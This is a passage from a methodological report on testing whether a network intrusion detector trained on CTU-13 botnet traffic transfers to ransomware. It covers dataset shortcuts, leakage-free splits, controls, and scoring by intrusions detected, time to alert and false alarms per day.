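| CTU-SME-11 | 2023 | Mixed malware and attacks, 99 million flows, packets | Yes, from real users | Infection, internal attacks, exfiltration | Raises few false alarms, and detects attacks among that traffic |
| CESNET-CC25 | 2025 | Six botnet families, 32 recordings, packets | Flows from an academic network | C2 | Recognises newer botnets |

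### Malware from one network, benign traffic from another

Researchers often fill the gap in benign traffic by adding a recording from elsewhere. Suppose every malicious flow comes from network A and every benign flow from network B. A flow is then malicious exactly when it comes from A, so for any features *x*:

P(malicious | *x*) = P(network A | *x*)

Each network's flows all have the same label, so a classifier can label the training data perfectly just by learning to tell the two networks apart. More flows from the same networks can't fix this, because the network would still determine the label.

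In an invented example, computers in a malware laboratory open connections to outside servers in about 5 milliseconds, while those on a campus take about 30. A decision tree that flags every connection opened in under 15 milliseconds has an F1 of 1.00 on the merged data, even though it contains no information about malware. In a hospital where connections open in 8 milliseconds, the tree flags everything. If 1% of that hospital's flows are malicious, the tree's precision is 0.01 and its F1 about 0.02. In another hospital, where connections take 40 milliseconds to open, it flags nothing.

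Deleting addresses doesn't solve the problem, because TTL values, packet sizes, connection speeds and exporter settings can all identify a network.

*Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence by Network Forensic Analysis* (2026) merges traffic from Ryuk and GandCrab as they encrypted a shared folder with benign traffic from public repositories. If few of the public recordings contain file sharing, a classifier could do well by flagging any use of a shared folder, including an employee opening a spreadsheet.

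Sandbox collections such as ISOT include harmless programs run in the same sandbox as the ransomware, so a classifier cannot separate the two classes by recognising the network. However, a harmless program started alone on an empty machine produces little of the traffic found in a busy office, so a low false positive rate on these captures would be poor evidence of a low rate in an office.

Merging captures from two networks does less harm when it happens only in the test set. A frozen detector trained elsewhere can't learn the difference between the two networks, but it may still react to it. If it gives high scores to all traffic from the malware laboratory, its recall will be misleadingly high. Scoring the clean minutes before infection in the WannaCry captures is a quick check for this, but a full test needs further controls. Precision on a merged test set is also artificial, because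 the tester sets the base rate by choosing how much of each recording to include.

### A small set that covers several families, years and networks

Three of these collections would be enough for a first test. The Navarre repository has traffic from 26 ransomware families from 2015 to 2020, including the encryption stage. CTU-SME-11 has benign traffic from real users in 2023, along with internal attacks and exfiltration on the same network. Packet files from malware-traffic-analysis.net add loader and control traffic from 2025 and 2026, though they would need to be labelled by hand and selected before running the detector.

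The tester should keep the three results separate. False alarms on the Prague devices and recall on the Navarre ransomware come from different networks and sensors, so combining them into one F1 score would recreate the merging problem. Anyone who also wants to test self-spreading malware can add the WannaCry pair with little extra effort.

The largest gap is ransomware from after 2020. All captures in this set from after that date are of loaders or general malware, so a good result would not support a claim about LockBit or Akira while they encrypt files. The recordings by Hatungimana and colleagues could narrow this gap if a tester can get the packets, but they cover the same stage as the Navarre repository.

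The set also has no capture of an operator who moves through a company by remote desktop over several days, uploads tens of gigabytes and then starts the encryption. Because its captures of the different attack stages come from unrelated infections, a tester can't measure how many hours of warning a detector would have given. Incident responders sometimes have suitable records. The DFIR Report, for example, gave Zeek's byte counts and durations for both large uploads in the Akira case. Anonymised flows from a few such intrusions, together with the victim's ordinary traffic from the same week, would be more useful for this purpose than another thousand sandbox runs.

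## How should a transfer test be set up?

If a team ran a Neris classifier on a few ransomware recordings, the score would be hard to interpret because the malware family, network, year and sensor would all have changed. Outsiders also couldn't tell which decisions the team made after seeing the results. The protocol below settles those decisions in advance. The example is a random forest trained on CTU-13 scenario 1, but the steps suit any flow classifier.

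### State the claim

A transfer test needs a more specific claim than "detects ransomware". A testable claim is that the forest raises an alarm before the ransomware has encrypted 100 shared files, for at least 13 of 26 families dated 2015 to 2020. The claim should also specify that the sensor sits beside the file server and that the forest raises no more than 20 false alarms a day on a network of 500 computers.

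Writing down the goal before the test stops the team from changing it to match the result. The number of ransomware families tested limits how general the claim can be, even if the detector catches them all.

The stage of the intrusion matters because an alarm during encryption is much less useful than one during the first scan. According to *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), widely used benchmarks emphasise the late stages of attacks, so a good score on them is little evidence that a classifier gives early warning. The sensor's position also matters, because traffic between an office computer and a nearby file server may never cross a router like the university one where the Czech team recorded scenario 1.

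### Rebuild the features from packets

The team next runs one flow exporter, with the same version and timeouts, over the packets of every capture, including the training capture. For scenario 1, the team should use the shortened router recording, because one sensor recorded both the bot's traffic and everyone else's there. The exporter must read packet lengths from the headers, since CTU kept only the first 42 to 66 bytes of each packet in that recording.

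Apruzzese and colleagues describe a flow record as the result of the communication, the network it took place on, and the exporter's configuration. Using one exporter holds only the configuration constant, so the records still reflect the network they came from.

Apruzzese and colleagues replaced each address with a flag for "internal" or "external" to remove some of these traces. The team can do the same, and should also drop timestamps, flow identifiers and any field that exists in only one capture. Apruzzese and colleagues also discarded the few flows that lasted longer than 150 seconds. A ransomware test should keep flows that long, because they include both of the 40 GB uploads that Zeek logged in the Akira intrusion.

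Timestamps are especially harmful as inputs. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) tested classifiers on 126 captures from a network of connected devices. They kept whole captures out of training and measured F1 averaged over attack and benign traffic. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, scored 92.6% on traffic behaviour alone and 99.3% once they added timestamps. Each type of attack had its own recording period, so the model could recognise attacks by when they were recorded. Holding out whole captures didn't prevent this, because the training data still included other captures of the same attack from the same period.

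Removing addresses and other host identifiers made almost no difference (88.4% with them, 88.1% without). Removing ports and application fields as well raised the score to 92.6%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 6 to 8 points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

Deciding whether to include ports as features is harder. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* notes that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another. Port 25, for instance, is a real sign of a spam bot but doesn't help detect ransomware. The team can train one version of the classifier with ports and one without, then test both.

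Dropping a feature means retraining, so the team has to finish this step before it freezes the detector. It should also run the whole pipeline on a practice capture that isn't part of the test and check that every feature has plausible values. This check would have exposed the 12 missing features in aRGus.

### Freeze the detector and set the threshold

The freeze covers the exporter settings, feature code, scaling constants, window length and alarm rule as well as the model's weights.

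Many neural networks need each feature divided by its largest value, and that value should come from the training data. If the largest training flow is 40 MB but the test data include a 40 GB upload, taking the maximum over all the data shrinks every training flow to 0.001 or less, and the test data have then influenced the model. *ST-GAT* (2026), which presents a neural network for intrusion detection, calls this pre-split contamination and avoids it by fitting the scaler to the training data only. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also lists scaling over the whole dataset among the causes of overly optimistic results.

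The team should freeze several models, each trained on a different random sample, and report the results of every one. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a random forest trained without port scans detected 81% to 85% of port-scan flows in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three.

To set the alarm threshold, the team records a week of ordinary traffic on the deployment network, scores it with the frozen model, and picks the threshold that would have given an acceptable number of alarms. This needs no attack examples, so any site can do it.

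In the example, 500 computers scored every 30 seconds produce 1.44 million windows a day. A false positive rate of 1%, a common target in research, would mean 14,400 false alarms daily. To keep to 20 a day, only about 140 of the week's 10 million windows may score above the threshold. A single bot already active on the network for 70 minutes would fill 140 windows and could push the threshold above its own scores. An analyst should therefore inspect the highest-scoring windows and remove any confirmed as malicious.

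The false alarm rate may still drift. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on earlier traffic, but the rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6% on later traffic from the same five-day recording.

The team also reports the result at the original threshold, chosen on the training network, because that is how the detector would perform as delivered. The result at the local threshold shows whether the detector still ranks malicious traffic above ordinary traffic after an adjustment any site can make. If recall is 5% at the original threshold and 70% at the local one, with few false alarms, the ranking transferred even though the threshold did not.

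The threshold must be set without using any test traffic. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) covers detectors that analyse records of activity on a computer. Some of them set the threshold from all the scores in the test period, or rely on the period containing malicious outliers. When a detector is in use, future scores aren't available and nobody knows whether an attack is coming.

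### Open the test data once

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* gives a good example of this step. Before testing his XGBoost classifier, Isidoro Román set aside Wednesday's traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and recorded the file's checksum so that any later change to the file could be detected. He chose a threshold of 0.8211 using the other days, then opened the Wednesday file once to test the classifier, which had a recall of 0.024.

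Afterwards he published the results at other thresholds. At a threshold of 0.01, recall would have been 0.559, 23 times higher, with 4,478 false alarms an hour. If he had chosen the threshold after opening the file, he could have reported the higher recall without mentioning the false alarms.

A checksum proves that nobody changed the file, but someone could still have looked at it, and the CIC-IDS2017 attack schedule is public. A colleague outside the team can hold the labels until the detector's predictions are final. Testing on ransomware that first appeared after the freeze is even better, because nobody could have tuned the detector to it.

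If the team finds a bug after opening the data, it should publish the original result, then fix the bug and mark the new result as exploratory. The team also needs to freeze the controls described below when it freezes the detector. Otherwise it could choose the comparison that makes the detector look best.

### What each way of splitting prevents

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* defines data snooping as training a model on information that would not be available in practice. How a team divides its recordings into training and test sets determines which information leaks from the test set into training.

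| Split | What it keeps apart | Leak it prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual flows | Reuse of the very same record | Copies and near-copies from one attack |
| Time | Earlier and later traffic | Training on later behaviour | An attack or window that spans the cut |
| Campaign | Whole attacks | Near-copies from one attack | Traits of the tool, laboratory or recording period |
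| Family | All samples of one malware family | Familiarity with that family's habits | Code or tools shared with other families |
| Network | All traffic from one site | Familiarity with its machines, users and speeds | The same attack tool used at both sites |

With a random 70/30 split, even an attack that produced only ten flows has a 97% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets (1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰). Exact copies made up 18% of the usable flows in the repaired CIC-IDS2017. Removing them helps, but near-copies remain.

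Roy and Minu measured the effect by comparing a random split with one that held out whole captures. For LightGBM with every feature except timestamps, recall was 93.5% with the random split and 80.6% with whole captures held out. The average F1 hardly differed because precision was lower with the random split, so anyone who compared only F1 would have missed the leak. Leakage may not explain the whole difference in recall, since the two test sets also contained different mixes of captures.

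A time split keeps a classifier from training on traffic later than its test data, but the cut can fall in the middle of an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* put the earliest 70% of each attack type in the training set and the rest in the test set, so flows from one attack could appear in both. The table compares the share of attack flows detected under this split and under a random one. The last two columns show the results when training excluded the whole attack type.

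| Model | Familiar type, random split | Familiar type, time split | Unfamiliar type, random split | Unfamiliar type, time split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

Splitting by time lowered these models' scores by at most 8 points, while removing the attack type lowered them by between 24 and 78. A good score on a time split is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on new attacks.

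Overlapping windows of traffic cause another leak where the training and test data are split. If each window holds 20 flows and the next one starts one flow later, the two share 19 flows. *ST-GAT* avoids this by starting each window where the previous one ends. With windows measured in seconds, the team can leave a gap at least as long as a window between the training and test data. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets from industrial control systems, warns that a time split can leak through overlapping windows and through scaling or thresholds based on test data.

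Campos used experiment-wise leave-one-out cross-validation, a method first developed for predicting operating system failures. It never splits a campaign between training and test data. With five campaigns, a researcher trains five models, each on four campaigns, and tests each model on the campaign left out of its training.

Public datasets rarely mark where a campaign begins and ends, so Campos sometimes treated each day as a campaign. This works only if no attack continues into the next day, and it also holds out any unrelated attacks from the same day. The training data may still contain attacks of the same types as those held out. On UNSW-NB15, where every attack type occurs in all four parts of the recording, his random forest had a balanced accuracy (the mean of recall on attacks and recall on benign traffic) of 99.3% when one whole part was held out.

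Splitting the data by family can fail when families are related. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, three models detected distributed floods without training on them, plausibly because the training data still included similar floods from single machines. A team testing on ransomware should therefore hold out each family together with its renamed versions and close relatives. The team also can't use altered copies of known attacks in place of new families. Those three models and a fourth detected at least 90.9% of moderately altered attacks but on average only 22.8% to 76.2% of an unfamiliar type.

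For splits by network, Apruzzese and colleagues list ten combinations of training and test data, which differ in where the attacks come from and whether their types match. All ten use benign traffic from the same network for training and testing. The researchers advise against moving a trained model to another network because networks vary so much. This is sensible for a company that can collect its own benign traffic, but testing whether a frozen detector works on a new network requires changing the benign traffic too.

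### TESSERACT's rules for time-ordered tests

The best-known rules for tests across several years come from research on Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, require that:

1. every training sample is older than every test sample;
2. the malicious and benign samples in each test period come from the same dates;
3. the share of malware in the test set is close to its share in real use.

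They applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin, a malware classifier, had an F1 of 0.91 in tenfold cross-validation, which mixes the years. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years, its F1 was 0.58. For MaMaDroid, another classifier, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

Breaking the second rule can let a classifier tell malware from benign apps by age instead of behaviour. If all the malware is older, the classifier can separate the two by which Android functions existed when each app was written.

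They also proposed a measure of ageing, the area under time (AUT). The tester divides the test data into *N* equal periods, computes a score *f* for each, and averages neighbouring pairs:

AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

For F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive periods, AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. Over 24 months, with all three rules in force, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 of the three in the original publications, but that score came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware, which breaks the third rule.

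Network tests can adopt the rules more easily than the measure. Pendlebury and colleagues had over 1,000 apps for most months, whereas the Navarre repository has 26 ransomware families over about five years. Monthly scores would be mostly noise, and even yearly scores would depend on a few families.

A detector trained on traffic from 2011 meets the first rule automatically. The second is harder to meet, because the Navarre ransomware dates from 2015 to 2020 and the benign traffic in CTU-SME-11 is from 2023. The recording date matters as well as the malware's date, because an old program on a new computer sends its traffic through a new operating system. A team that chooses how much of each recording to include can't meet the third rule, which is another reason to report recall and false alarms separately.

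The size of the Android decline can't be assumed to hold for network traffic. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 Android apps from five years and found less drift in added case studies on Windows programs and PDF files. None of these studies covers network flows.

### A ladder of tests

The team trains the detector once, on the first four hours of scenario 1, then tests it on traffic that differs more and more from the training data. Ideally, each test changes only one thing from the test before, so the team can tell what causes a failure.

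| Rung | Test traffic | Intended change | What a fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The last two hours of scenario 1 | Time of day | The detector learned one phase of the infection |
| 2 | Neris in scenarios 2 and 9 | Recording | It learned details of one recording |
| 3 | Another CTU-13 family | Malware family | It learned Neris, or spam, and not botnets in general |
| 4 | A newer botnet | Year | Its features or cut-offs are out of date |
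| 5 | Ransomware on a familiar network | Type of malware | Ransomware lacks the behaviour it relies on |
| 6 | Ransomware on a new network | Network | It depends on how the old network behaved |

The first rung mainly tests the pipeline. A detector that fails there probably has a bug or far too little training data, so the team should investigate before opening any other test data.

On the second rung, scenario 2 changes very little, since the same virtual machine ran Neris the next day under the same bandwidth cap. Scenario 9 has more machines and several changes to the cap. CTU published the time of each change, so the team can score the traffic before and after it. If recall drops only when the cap rises, the detector was relying on the cap.

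The third rung tests another family from the same campus and month. That family has different code and usually does something different, such as flooding a victim, so either difference could change the classifier's performance. Testing on several families, some that send mail and some that don't, would help separate the two causes.

From the fourth rung on, existing data can't isolate the intended change, because a newer botnet capture usually differs in family and network as well as year. A Windows botnet from the Stratosphere Laboratory's later captures would introduce fewer differences than the router and camera botnets in CESNET-CC25, since it comes from the same university and type of machine as Neris. To isolate the year, the team would need to run Neris on a current network with working control servers.

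The fifth rung has a similar gap, since nobody recorded ransomware on the 2011 campus. Stratosphere's WannaCry captures are the closest substitute, but they were made six years later in a small laboratory. It would be better to record a botnet and several ransomware families on one isolated network in the same week, then train a second detector on the botnet traffic and test it on the ransomware traffic. This would not test the original Neris detector, but it would show how much detection performance drops between botnet and ransomware when little else changes.

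Almost everything changes on the sixth rung, so it is the closest to real use but makes the causes of any failure hardest to identify. The team can isolate part of the change by running the detector on only the new network's benign traffic. If false alarms rise sharply at the original threshold, unfamiliar benign traffic is at least part of the problem.

The recall lost when the malware family and the network both change may not equal the sum of the losses from each change alone. In an invented example, recall is 0.95 on a familiar family and network, 0.70 when only the family changes and 0.80 when only the network changes. Adding the two losses predicts a recall of 0.55 when both change, but actual recall might be 0.15, because each change removes evidence that could have made up for the other. Where the data allow, the team should test all four combinations of familiar and new families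 and networks.

If a detector fails one test on the ladder, the team should still run the rest. A detector that misses Rbot but catches ransomware on a new network may be detecting behaviour that Neris and ransomware share. More likely, it is responding to features of the laboratory where the ransomware was recorded, and the controls can show whether it is.

### Controls

The first control is a model that uses only ports and protocol, with the same algorithm, training data and threshold procedure as the full detector. If it does as well as the full detector, packet sizes and timings add nothing. It may do very well in the Neris tests because Neris sends spam over port 25, and that would count as a success at finding spam bots. If it also does well on ransomware, the team should check whether the ransomware recordings contain more traffic on some port than the benign ones.

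The second control is a classifier that identifies the source network of benign traffic. The team gives it equal amounts from the ransomware laboratory and the deployment network, using the same features as the detector. If its accuracy is about 50%, the features reveal little about the source network, but if it is 98%, the detector could use the network as a shortcut, although it may not.

A more direct check is to count the detector's alarms on clean traffic from the ransomware laboratory. If it flags 90% of the ransomware windows and 85% of the clean ones, it is mostly responding to traits that all of the laboratory's traffic shares. The team may use these counts to remove features only if the counts come from practice captures. After opening the test data, the team may use counts from those data only to help explain the score.

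Comparing the classifier with simple rules and current signatures shows whether machine learning was necessary. One rule might flag any computer that contacts more than a set number of addresses in 30 seconds, and another might flag any that exchanges more than a set amount of data with the file server. The team chooses the limits using the same week of benign traffic, so that the rules also raise at most 20 false alarms a day.

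A signature system such as Suricata needs complete packets because many of its rules search their contents. Running it on CTU's shortened files would unfairly lower its detection rate. Current rules have the benefit of hindsight on malware from 2017, so the team should run both today's rules and, if it can find them, rules from before the test malware appeared. It should also archive the rules it uses, since Isidoro Román looked for the rules of August 2011 and could not find them.

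The last control is a reference model trained on other ransomware families. These families are older than the test families and unrelated to them. The model uses the same exporter, features, algorithm and threshold procedure as the Neris detector. Without this model, a team whose Neris detector fails can't tell whether Neris was unsuitable training data or the features could never have revealed ransomware.

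| Neris detector | Reference model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the ransomware | Detects it | The features are good enough, but Neris was unsuitable training data |
| Misses it | Misses it | The features or the sensor's position hide the attack, or the ransomware training data were too few |
| Detects it | Detects it | The detector transferred, unless another control explains the result |
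| Detects it | Misses it | A shortcut or an error in the test |

Roy and Minu give an example where the features may be inadequate. They trained four types of model to detect malware that hid its control messages in DNS lookups, using only the behaviour of individual flows. All four had a recall of zero on new captures. A single malicious lookup has about the same size and duration as an ordinary one, so a different algorithm would probably not have helped. The malicious lookups were also very rare (1,611 among more than a million flows), which may have contributed to the failure. Roy and Minu suggest combining many flows over time, but they haven't tested this.

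The reference model could also score well by recognising traffic from the ransomware laboratory rather than the ransomware itself, which would lead the team to overestimate what the features can detect. Its training data should include harmless programs and ordinary file sharing from that laboratory, and the ransomware families held out for testing should preferably come from a different laboratory.

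## How should the results be scored and read?

The scores should show whether a network's administrators would have learned of the intrusion in time, and how many false alarms they would have had to investigate. Many papers would combine the alert log and the labelled flows into an F1 score over all flows, which is a poor choice for ransomware because it gives neither.

### Why F1 over flows misleads

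The number of flows in an attack stage has little to do with how much the stage matters. Suppose an intrusion produces 10,000 malicious flows: 9,700 from an internal port scan, 250 from contact with a control server, and 50 from remote-desktop sessions and uploads. Detector A flags all the scan flows but no other malicious flows, so its recall is 0.97. Detector B does the same for the control traffic, so its recall is 0.025. If both raise equally few false alarms, A has a far higher F1. But if the control traffic started five hours before the scan, as in the July 2025 Akira case, B would give the earlier warning.

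The Neris traffic is just as uneven. According to *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, Zeek logged 31,736 connections for the bot, of which 8,896 were DNS lookups and only 63 were recognisable mail sessions. A classifier that flagged only the DNS lookups would have a recall of 28%, while one that flagged only the mail sessions would have a recall of 0.2%, even though spam is much better evidence of infection than a DNS lookup.

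Recall also depends on how the tools count traffic records. 600 correct alerts would give a recall of 93% against the 646 selected flows, 4% against the 14,255 distinct conversations and 2% against Zeek's 31,736 connections. In the Akira case, missing the shorter of the two large uploads would add one false negative in Zeek's records, but 273 with an exporter that writes a record every minute.

Averages weighted by flow count can hide failures on rare attacks. Campos trained a random forest to classify each flow in UNSW-NB15 by type. Its weighted recall was 80.5%, but its unweighted average recall over the ten classes was 38.2%, because the forest was consistently right only on benign traffic and one common attack class.

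The mix of malicious and benign flows can even change which detector looks better (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, 2020). For example, one detector might have a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1%, and another 0.60 and 0.01%. When half of the flows are malicious, their F1 scores are 0.97 and 0.75. When one flow in 10,000 is malicious, the scores fall to 0.02 and 0.46. Researchers often keep every attack flow and discard most of the benign ones, which makes precision and F1 too high (*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, 2018).

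### Count intrusions, hours and false alarms

Four measures are more useful:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Intrusions detected | Intrusions with at least one correct alert, divided by all intrusions tested |
| Time to alert | Time from the first malicious flow to the first correct alert |
| Timely alerts | Share of all intrusions with a correct alert before the main upload, and share with one before encryption |
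| False alarms per day | Alerts on harmless activity, divided by the days of benign traffic, with the number of computers stated |

In *Sherlock*, a dataset of attacks on simulated power grids, Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025) recommend similar measures: attacks detected, false alarms and average time to detection. They count a continuous signal as one alarm, and they count an alarm that starts before the attack as false. A ransomware test needs equally explicit rules. For example, the team could merge all alerts about one computer within an hour, as long as it applies the same rule to correct and false alerts.

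An average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out the intrusions a detector missed. Suppose one detector catches 2 of 12 intrusions after ten minutes each. Another catches the same two just as fast, and eight more after three hours each. The second is better, but its average is 2 hours and 26 minutes instead of 10 minutes. Reporting the share of all 12 intrusions detected within ten minutes, within an hour and within a day avoids this problem.

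Detection delay should be measured to the time the detector could have raised the alert, not to the start time in the flow record. In the Akira case, an alert on the first internal scan would have come more than 30 hours before the main theft, while an alert based on Zeek's record of the upload would have come only after it, yet both would count as detecting the intrusion. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* suggests an "early detection rate", the share of attacks identified before their late stages, but found that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 still dominate published work. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* found that few studies of industrial networks report delay or alarm burden, although detectors with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in both.

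Some recordings cover only one stage of an attack. The Navarre captures, for example, start at or near encryption, so hours of warning are not a meaningful measure for them. The number of files encrypted before the alert is a better measure, and it can be counted from the repository's log of file operations.

Counting intrusions also makes lucky hits more likely. Suppose a detector raises 20 alarms a day at random on a network of 500 computers, and an intrusion affects 20 of those computers for 44 hours. The chance that at least one alarm names an affected computer is about 77%. An alarm should therefore count only if it is raised on a flow that belongs to the attack. If the attack produced 10,000 of the network's 18 million flows in that period, the chance of a lucky hit falls to about 2%.

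Detection and false alarms should be reported separately. *Event-Native Symbolic-Temporal Spike Encoding Framework for Heterogeneous Cyber Streams* (2026) combines them into one number to train its detectors, which need a single objective. The number is the share of attacks with at least one alarm minus the share of benign packets that arrive during an alarm. It would be too lenient as a reported result, since a detector that detected every attack could score 0.99 even if 100,000 of every 10 million benign packets arrived during an alarm.

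One correct alert may also give an investigator too little information. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* found that several detectors of malicious activity on computers flagged the attacks but identified too few of the processes involved to support an investigation. A network test can therefore report the share of affected machines that the detector flagged.

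### The CTU-13 metric

Similar concerns led García and colleagues to the metric behind their 2014 scores, which rates addresses in five-minute windows. An infected address counts as detected in a window if the detector flags it at least once. Window number *n* has the weight

*w*(*n*) = 1 + e^(−α*n*), with α = 0.01

and the four totals, summed over all windows, are:

- tTP = Σ *w*(*n*) × (infected addresses flagged / infected addresses present)
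- tFN = Σ *w*(*n*) × (infected addresses missed / infected addresses present)
- tFP = Σ (normal addresses flagged / normal addresses present)
- tTN = Σ (normal addresses not flagged / normal addresses present)

Precision is tTP/(tTP + tFP), recall is tTP/(tTP + tFN), and F1 is their harmonic mean. Garcia's public tool, *Botnet Detectors Comparer*, computes both these scores and ordinary flow-by-flow ones.

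Scoring by address was an improvement, because a bot that sends a thousand flows in five minutes counts only once. But the time weighting is weak, because the weight starts at 1.99 and never drops below 1, so even a very late detection gets half the credit of an immediate one. Requiring a detection in every window can also favour the wrong detector. A 44-hour intrusion with one infected machine active throughout has 528 five-minute windows. A detector that flags the machine only in the first window has a recall of 0.3%. A detector that misses the first 39 hours and then flags the machine in every window has a recall of 9.6%, about 30 times higher, although the theft is already under way when it raises its first alert.

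Dividing false alarms by the number of normal addresses hides their absolute count, which determines how much work the analysts have. The baseline that always predicts "Botnet" beat all three detectors on Neris and in the other two test scenarios, partly because Background traffic was missing. García and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison should also show how many infected addresses each method found.

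The published tables are also inconsistent. For a given scenario, tTP + tFN should be the same for every detector, because it is the total weight of the windows with an active bot. In scenario 1 it is 65.5 for BClus and for the always-"Botnet" rule, but about 110.6 for BotHunter. The other four scenarios have similar gaps. The team probably scored BotHunter with different settings, so BotHunter's scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

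### What the base rate does to precision

Let *r* be recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate. By Bayes' theorem:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.017%, the rate that Isidoro Román reported for aRGus on Neris. It flags 950 malicious flows and about 1,700 harmless ones, so its precision is 950/2,650, or 36%. If recall falls to 0.30 on unfamiliar ransomware, the detector flags 300 malicious flows and the same 1,700 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 300/2,000, or 15%.

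*The base-rate fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example with the same base rate. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. An earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that researchers still don't have a clear idea of how low that rate has to be. On the network above, a limit of 20 false alarms a day would require a rate of 0.0002%.

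A classifier with high precision in a test can therefore have very low precision where attacks are rarer. On the Wednesday traffic of CIC-IDS2017, where 36% of flows were attacks, the XGBoost classifier in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* had 98.7% precision and 2.4% recall. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.018%. With that rate and the same recall, precision would be 1.3% if one flow in 10,000 were malicious.

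The false positive rate of 0.017% is an estimate based on only two false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.06%. On the example network, the low end would give 200 false alarms a day and the high end 6,000. At a recall of 0.95, precision would be 83% and 14% respectively. Even this range is too narrow, because nearly all the flows came from one infected machine. aRGus's rules flagged 6.61% of flows on bigFlows, and the same rate on the example network's harmless flows would produce about 661,000 false alarms a day.

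Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding test data to imitate the real mix of classes. It is better to keep all the data, measure recall and the false positive rate as accurately as possible, and then calculate precision for several base rates. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.0002% would take about 1.5 million independent harmless flows with no false alarms. On most days a network has no intrusion, so every alarm is false and precision is zero, which is another reason to report false alarms per day first.

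### An invented example with twelve families

Suppose a team tests a frozen Neris-trained detector and a reference model, trained on other ransomware, on 12 ransomware families with one recording each. Both stay within 20 false alarms a day. All the results here are invented:

| | Reference model detects | Reference model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Neris detector detects | 5 | 0 |
| Neris detector misses | 5 | 2 |

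The Neris detector caught 5 of 12 ransomware families, or 42%. If the controls rule out a shortcut, this shows that a detector trained on Neris can catch some ransomware with a tolerable number of false alarms. The exact 95% interval runs from about 15% to 72%, so the detector may or may not catch most families. The 42% is also not an estimate of the share of attacks the detector would stop, because some families attack far more often than others and the team didn't choose these 12 at random.

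The reference model caught 10 of 12. The comparison should use only the five families on which the two models disagreed. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all five would favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or *p* = 0.0625. This is the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off, but this does not show that the models are equally good. The reference model caught twice as many families, including every one that the other model caught. The result suggests that Neris is the weaker training data, though chance remains a real possibility. The two families that both models missed provide no evidence about which training data are better.

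In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found the exact McNemar test too conservative and recommended the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Mid-*p* gives *p* = 0.031 for the same data. A team that picked its test after seeing the results could therefore choose whether to report a significant difference, so it should name the test when it freezes the detector.

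Testing more families would help considerably. With 24 families and the same proportions, the interval for the Neris detector would narrow to about 22–63%, and ten disagreements in the same direction would give an exact *p* of 0.002. With 60 families, the interval would be about 29–55%. The exact test can give a *p* below 0.05 only if the models disagree on at least six families. If the true rate at which the reference model alone catches a family is 42%, and the reverse never happens, the chance of at least six disagreements is 38% with 12 families and 83% with 18.

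These have to be new families, not more recordings of the same 12. Extra recordings still help show how reliably the detector catches each family, and the team should decide in advance how many runs it must detect for a family to count as caught.

### Common patterns and what they mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both models miss most families | Neris may not be at fault. |
| Only the reference model succeeds | Neris is poor training data for ransomware. |
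| The Neris detector succeeds, but the ports-only control does as well | The result may not hold for attacks on other ports. |
| The Neris detector succeeds, but flags clean traffic from the same laboratory just as often | It is reacting to the laboratory. |
| Recall over flows is high, but few intrusions are detected | One or two noisy recordings dominate the score. |
| Most alerts come after encryption begins | The detector may limit the damage but gives no early warning. |
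| Detection is good, but false alarms exceed the limit | Nobody could use the detector at this threshold. |

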